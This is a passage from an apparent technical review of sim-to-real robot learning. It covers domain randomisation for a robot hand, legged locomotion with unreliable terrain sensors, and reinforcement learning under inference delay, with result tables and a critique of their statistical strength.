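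The simulator changed three groups of conditions, the first of which was physics. At the start of each episode, it multiplied masses by a factor of 0.5 to 1.5, friction by 0.7 to 1.3 and joint damping by 0.3 to 3, and varied gravity and the size of the block. These values stayed fixed for the whole episode, so an agent with memory could infer them from how the block moved.

The second group was observation noise, with one error drawn per episode and another drawn at every step. Averaging over time reduces only the per-step error.

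The third group covered effects that the basic simulator lacked, including action delays, action noise, slack in the motors and small random pushes on the block. Position markers also froze briefly, at random or when something came close to them, which is the stuck-sensor fault described earlier.

The experiment excluded some of the hand's real sensor faults. Andrychowicz and colleagues withheld readings from the hand's touch and joint-angle sensors because they could not simulate the noise realistically. The touch readings, for example, vary with temperature and air pressure. The policy instead received fingertip positions measured by 16 tracking cameras around the hand.

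The table shows how many targets in a row each policy reached on the real hand, over ten trials.

| Policy | Simulated training conditions | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | All variations | 13 | 18.8 |
| LSTM | No observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| LSTM | Fixed physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| LSTM | No delays, slack, frozen markers or other added effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| LSTM | No variations | 0 | 1.1 |
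| Memoryless | All variations | 3.5 | 4.7 |

The results measure how well these policies work on a system they had not trained on, the real hand. Learning the task took about 3 years of simulated experience in the unvaried simulator and about 100 years when everything varied. But the policy trained without variations was nearly useless on the hand.

Leaving out the third group of effects, which included delays and frozen markers, cut the median from 13 to 2. Because these effects were all removed together, the result doesn't show how much training with delay contributed.

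Memory also reduced the share of attempted rotations that failed, from about 18% with the memoryless policy to about 5% with the LSTM. The two policies learned equally fast and equally well in the simulator without variations, so memory was useful only when conditions varied. After five seconds of simulated handling, the LSTM's memory held enough information to predict correctly whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

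Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the policy uses its memory to adapt to the particular hand and block. That fits the evidence, but memory could also help by averaging out noise, estimating speeds or tracking delayed commands. The comparison doesn't include a policy that received only the last few observations and actions, which would help separate these short-term uses from slower adaptation.

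The evidence for memory is also weaker than the evidence for randomisation. Andrychowicz and colleagues alternated trials of the five LSTM policies on the same robot but tested the memoryless policy at a different time. The hand often broke, and repairs could change how it behaved. Each row of the table describes a single trained policy, so the ten trials don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

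Training with noise mattered more when the real sensors were worse. With tracking cameras accurate to about 0.02 millimetres, the policies trained with and without noise had similar spreads of results. When ordinary cameras located the block instead, the position estimates were off by about 9 millimetres on average, and training without noise reduced the median result from 11.5 to 3.5. With so few trials, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in thirteen. The ordinary cameras' errors were larger than the simulated noise, so simulated noise may help even when it is smaller than the real error.

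OpenAI's follow-up, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), automated the choice of randomisation and attributed "emergent meta-learning" to policies with memory, meaning that the policy learns about its surroundings during use while its weights stay fixed. Clearing the memory mid-task can test this claim. Performance should drop after the reset and take several rotations to recover if the memory holds facts gathered slowly about the hand, but only a few steps if it holds just recent readings.

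### Terrain that the sensors misreport

The hand worked in a cage with carefully chosen sensors, whereas Miki and colleagues took a four-legged robot outdoors, where its terrain sensors often gave plausible but wrong readings. *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022), a review, lists the problems: reflections from snow and glass, overhanging objects, soft plants that looked like solid ground, and drift in the robot's estimate of its own position.

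In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki and colleagues trained a walking policy for a four-legged robot with noisy terrain heights. A recurrent network, the belief encoder, combines these heights with what the robot senses through its legs. If a foot sinks through ground that the terrain map shows as solid, the policy can rely less on the map. Memory helps because earlier footsteps provide evidence about whether the map is reliable now.

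*Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* reports that the robot coped with these faults without falling, and that it also hiked 2.2 kilometres to a mountain summit in 78 minutes without a fall. This is impressive for a policy that met so many faults at once, but a single hike can't establish a low failure rate. If falls occur at a constant rate per kilometre, 2.2 kilometres without one is still compatible with a rate as high as 1.4 per kilometre, at 95% confidence.

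Miki and colleagues also compared their policy with an earlier one that had no terrain sensors. The earlier policy had trained on rough ground it couldn't see, and it walked more slowly even on flat ground. The newer policy could check that the ground was flat and speed up. Seeing the terrain also caused a new kind of failure, in which the robot tried to walk around steps instead of climbing them. This comparison measures the value of having terrain sensors but doesn't isolate the value of learning when to distrust them.

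### Learning on the robot despite slow computation

Three recent projects trained policies on physical robots with inference latency present throughout. Training and test conditions therefore largely match, and the results measure how well a policy learns under delay.

El Asri, Laiche and colleagues (2025) tested their controller, RT-HCP, on swinging up and balancing a Furuta pendulum, a relative of the cart-pole in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with a pendulum at its end. The motor needs a command every 20 milliseconds, but RT-HCP takes 36 milliseconds to plan because it searches for good actions with a model of the physics. So it plans at least two commands at a time, and the motor carries them out while the computer works on the next plan. The planner also receives the commands not yet carried out and the readings it missed during the last computation. This is the augmented state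 described earlier, extended to several actions per decision.

| Method | Computing time | Minimum commands per plan | Average time to swing up |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, which doesn't plan | 16 ms | 1 | 2.45 s |
| RT-HCP | 36 ms | 2 | 1.67 s |
| TD-MPC | 47 ms | 3 | 2.28 s |
| PETS | 156 ms | 8 | never succeeded |

RT-HCP reached the reward needed to complete the task after 20 minutes of training, compared with 33 minutes for TD-MPC and 53 for TD3. PETS predicted the pendulum's motion better than TD-MPC, so El Asri and colleagues attribute PETS's failure to its long computing time. Eight commands take 160 milliseconds to carry out, a long time to leave a falling pendulum without a correction. But computing time may not be the only cause, because the methods also differ in their models and planning, and PETS needs to plan further ahead.

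All three planning methods received the same allowance for delay, so the experiment doesn't show how much that allowance helped. El Asri and colleagues also trained each method only once and tested it in ten episodes. Swing-up times varied by almost a second between episodes, so the gap of 0.6 seconds between RT-HCP and TD-MPC could easily be due to chance.

Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act While Waiting*, compared training with and without an allowance for delay. They used $\pi_{0.5}$, one of the models from the latency benchmark, to control a pair of UR5e robot arms. The three tasks were plugging a power connector into a box, putting a shoe into a narrow bag, and picking up a bag that was lying down and placing it in a set position. Computing a block of actions took ten control steps, or about 167 milliseconds at 60 steps per second.

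The model turns random noise into a block of actions. Zhu and colleagues use an existing method, DSRL, which leaves the model fixed and trains a small network to choose the noise. Their version, ARLI, also gives this network the actions that the arms will carry out during the computation and a camera image taken partway through it.

The model initially succeeded about 40% of the time. With ARLI, success approached 100% on all three tasks after 100 to 125 training episodes. DSRL without the additional inputs struggled to reach 80% on the connector and bag tasks in the same time, whether the arms paused during computation or kept moving. On the shoe task, it took nearly twice as long to match ARLI. These rates are averages over the last ten training episodes, so they are imprecise. Ten successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

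The pending actions seem to account for most of the gain. Without the later image, ARLI did about as well on the connector and shoe tasks but failed to reach a high success rate on the bag task. The later image was only three steps (50 milliseconds) newer than the first.

Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, introduce Real-Time EXPO-FT, a method that corrects actions just before the robot uses them. While the arm is moving, $\pi_{0.5}$ generates several blocks of actions from an older image. A small, fast network then adjusts them using the latest image, and a learned estimate of value selects one block.

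The large model took about 67 milliseconds to compute. On three of the four tasks, Dong and colleagues added 100 milliseconds of delay to simulate a slower computer or a larger model. Each reinforcement learning method had at most ten minutes of practice on the robot. The table shows successes in 30 trials per task. Real-time chunking is a form of asynchronous execution that fits each new block of actions to those already under way.

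| Training | Allowance for delay | Pick up moving block | Balance ball | Take object from another arm | Kick ball past defender | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | None | 19 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 42% |
| Demonstrations | Real-time chunking | 22 | 12 | 22 | 16 | 60% |
| Reinforcement (EXPO-FT) | None | 21 | 18 | 19 | 17 | 63% |
| Reinforcement (EXPO-FT) | Real-time chunking | 24 | 23 | 27 | 26 | 83% |
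| Reinforcement (Real-Time EXPO-FT) | Chunking and late corrections | 30 | 28 | 30 | 28 | 97% |

The abstract's reported gain, from 42% to 97% success, combines the effects of practice on the robot and delay handling. Among the policies that had practised, real-time chunking raised success from 63% to 83%, and late corrections raised it to 97%.

Some of that last improvement may come from extra inputs to the correcting network. On the ball-balancing task, it also received the positions of the plate and ball and the ball's velocity, and on the kicking task, it received the defender's position and velocity. On the other two tasks, which had no extra inputs, the method succeeded in all 60 trials, compared with 51 of 60 for practice with chunking alone. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so late corrections seem to help.

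Dong and colleagues chose the latencies partly to suit the methods they were comparing. They added none when the robot had to pick up a moving block, because methods that pause would almost never have succeeded with added latency. The overall averages depend on that choice. Even 30 successes in 30 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of almost 10%.

### How closely simulations matched the robots

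Dong and colleagues also tested their methods on ten simulated tasks with a four-step delay, so the methods' average scores can be compared across the two settings. RLPD, another method in the comparison, trains from scratch a small policy that is fast enough to act without delay.

| Method | Simulation | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 55% | 42% |
| Demonstrations with chunking | 80% | 60% |
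| DSRL | 62% | 61% |
| DSRL with chunking | 76% | 67% |
| EXPO-FT | 75% | 63% |
| EXPO-FT with chunking | 82% | 83% |
| Real-Time EXPO-FT | 96% | 97% |
| RLPD, no delay | 81% | 15% |

The best two methods were the same in both settings, and chunking always helped. RLPD did much worse on the robots than in simulation. It trained for 100,000 steps in simulation but only about 18,000 on the robots, where it also had to learn from camera images instead of exact positions and speeds. The simulations tested delay but left out other difficulties that probably mattered more for RLPD.

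The tasks and policies also differed between the two settings, so the table can't show how well any one policy's simulated score predicts its success. The OpenAI hand allows a closer comparison because Andrychowicz and colleagues ran their policies both in simulation and on the hand. The block policy averaged 43 successes in simulation and 19 on the hand. A version with one wrist joint locked averaged 44 in simulation and 26 on the hand. When ordinary cameras located the block, the averages were 30 and 15. With an eight-sided prism instead of the block, they were 29 and 8.

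The order was the same in simulation and on the hand, but the simulated scores predicted poorly how much success would drop. The real hand achieved 60% of the simulated average with the locked wrist but only 27% with the prism. Even with all its randomisation, the simulation did not reveal a weakness involving the wrist. Locking that joint made almost no difference in simulation, yet the most common failure on the real hand was dropping the object while the joint turned downwards.

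The experiments by Zhu and colleagues are more encouraging. In a simulated swimming task with chunking and a delay of four steps, the later observation clearly helped only if it was less than three steps old when the new actions began. On the UR5e arms, the delay was ten steps and the later image was seven steps old. It helped slightly on two of the three real tasks, which is roughly what one would expect from the simulation, although the simulated and real tasks have little in common.

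A direct test would run the same policy in simulation and on a robot, add the same sensor outage or delay to both, and compare the drops in success. The hand experiments used the same policies in both settings but didn't vary the faults during testing. Wen and colleagues varied latency in both settings, but the version of MolmoAct2 and the tasks they used on the robot arm differed from those in simulation.

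The published results may also come from unusually favourable conditions. In the camera-based hand trials, Andrychowicz and colleagues used a white background and wiped the object between runs. They also reported that the hand managed only a few rotations in a row with a sphere, a failure that another team might have left out.

Leaving out failures can distort the record even if every published number is correct. Suppose eight groups each run 30 trials of a robot policy with a true success rate of 80%. The best group will record about 27 successes on average. If only that group publishes, readers will see a success rate of about 90%.
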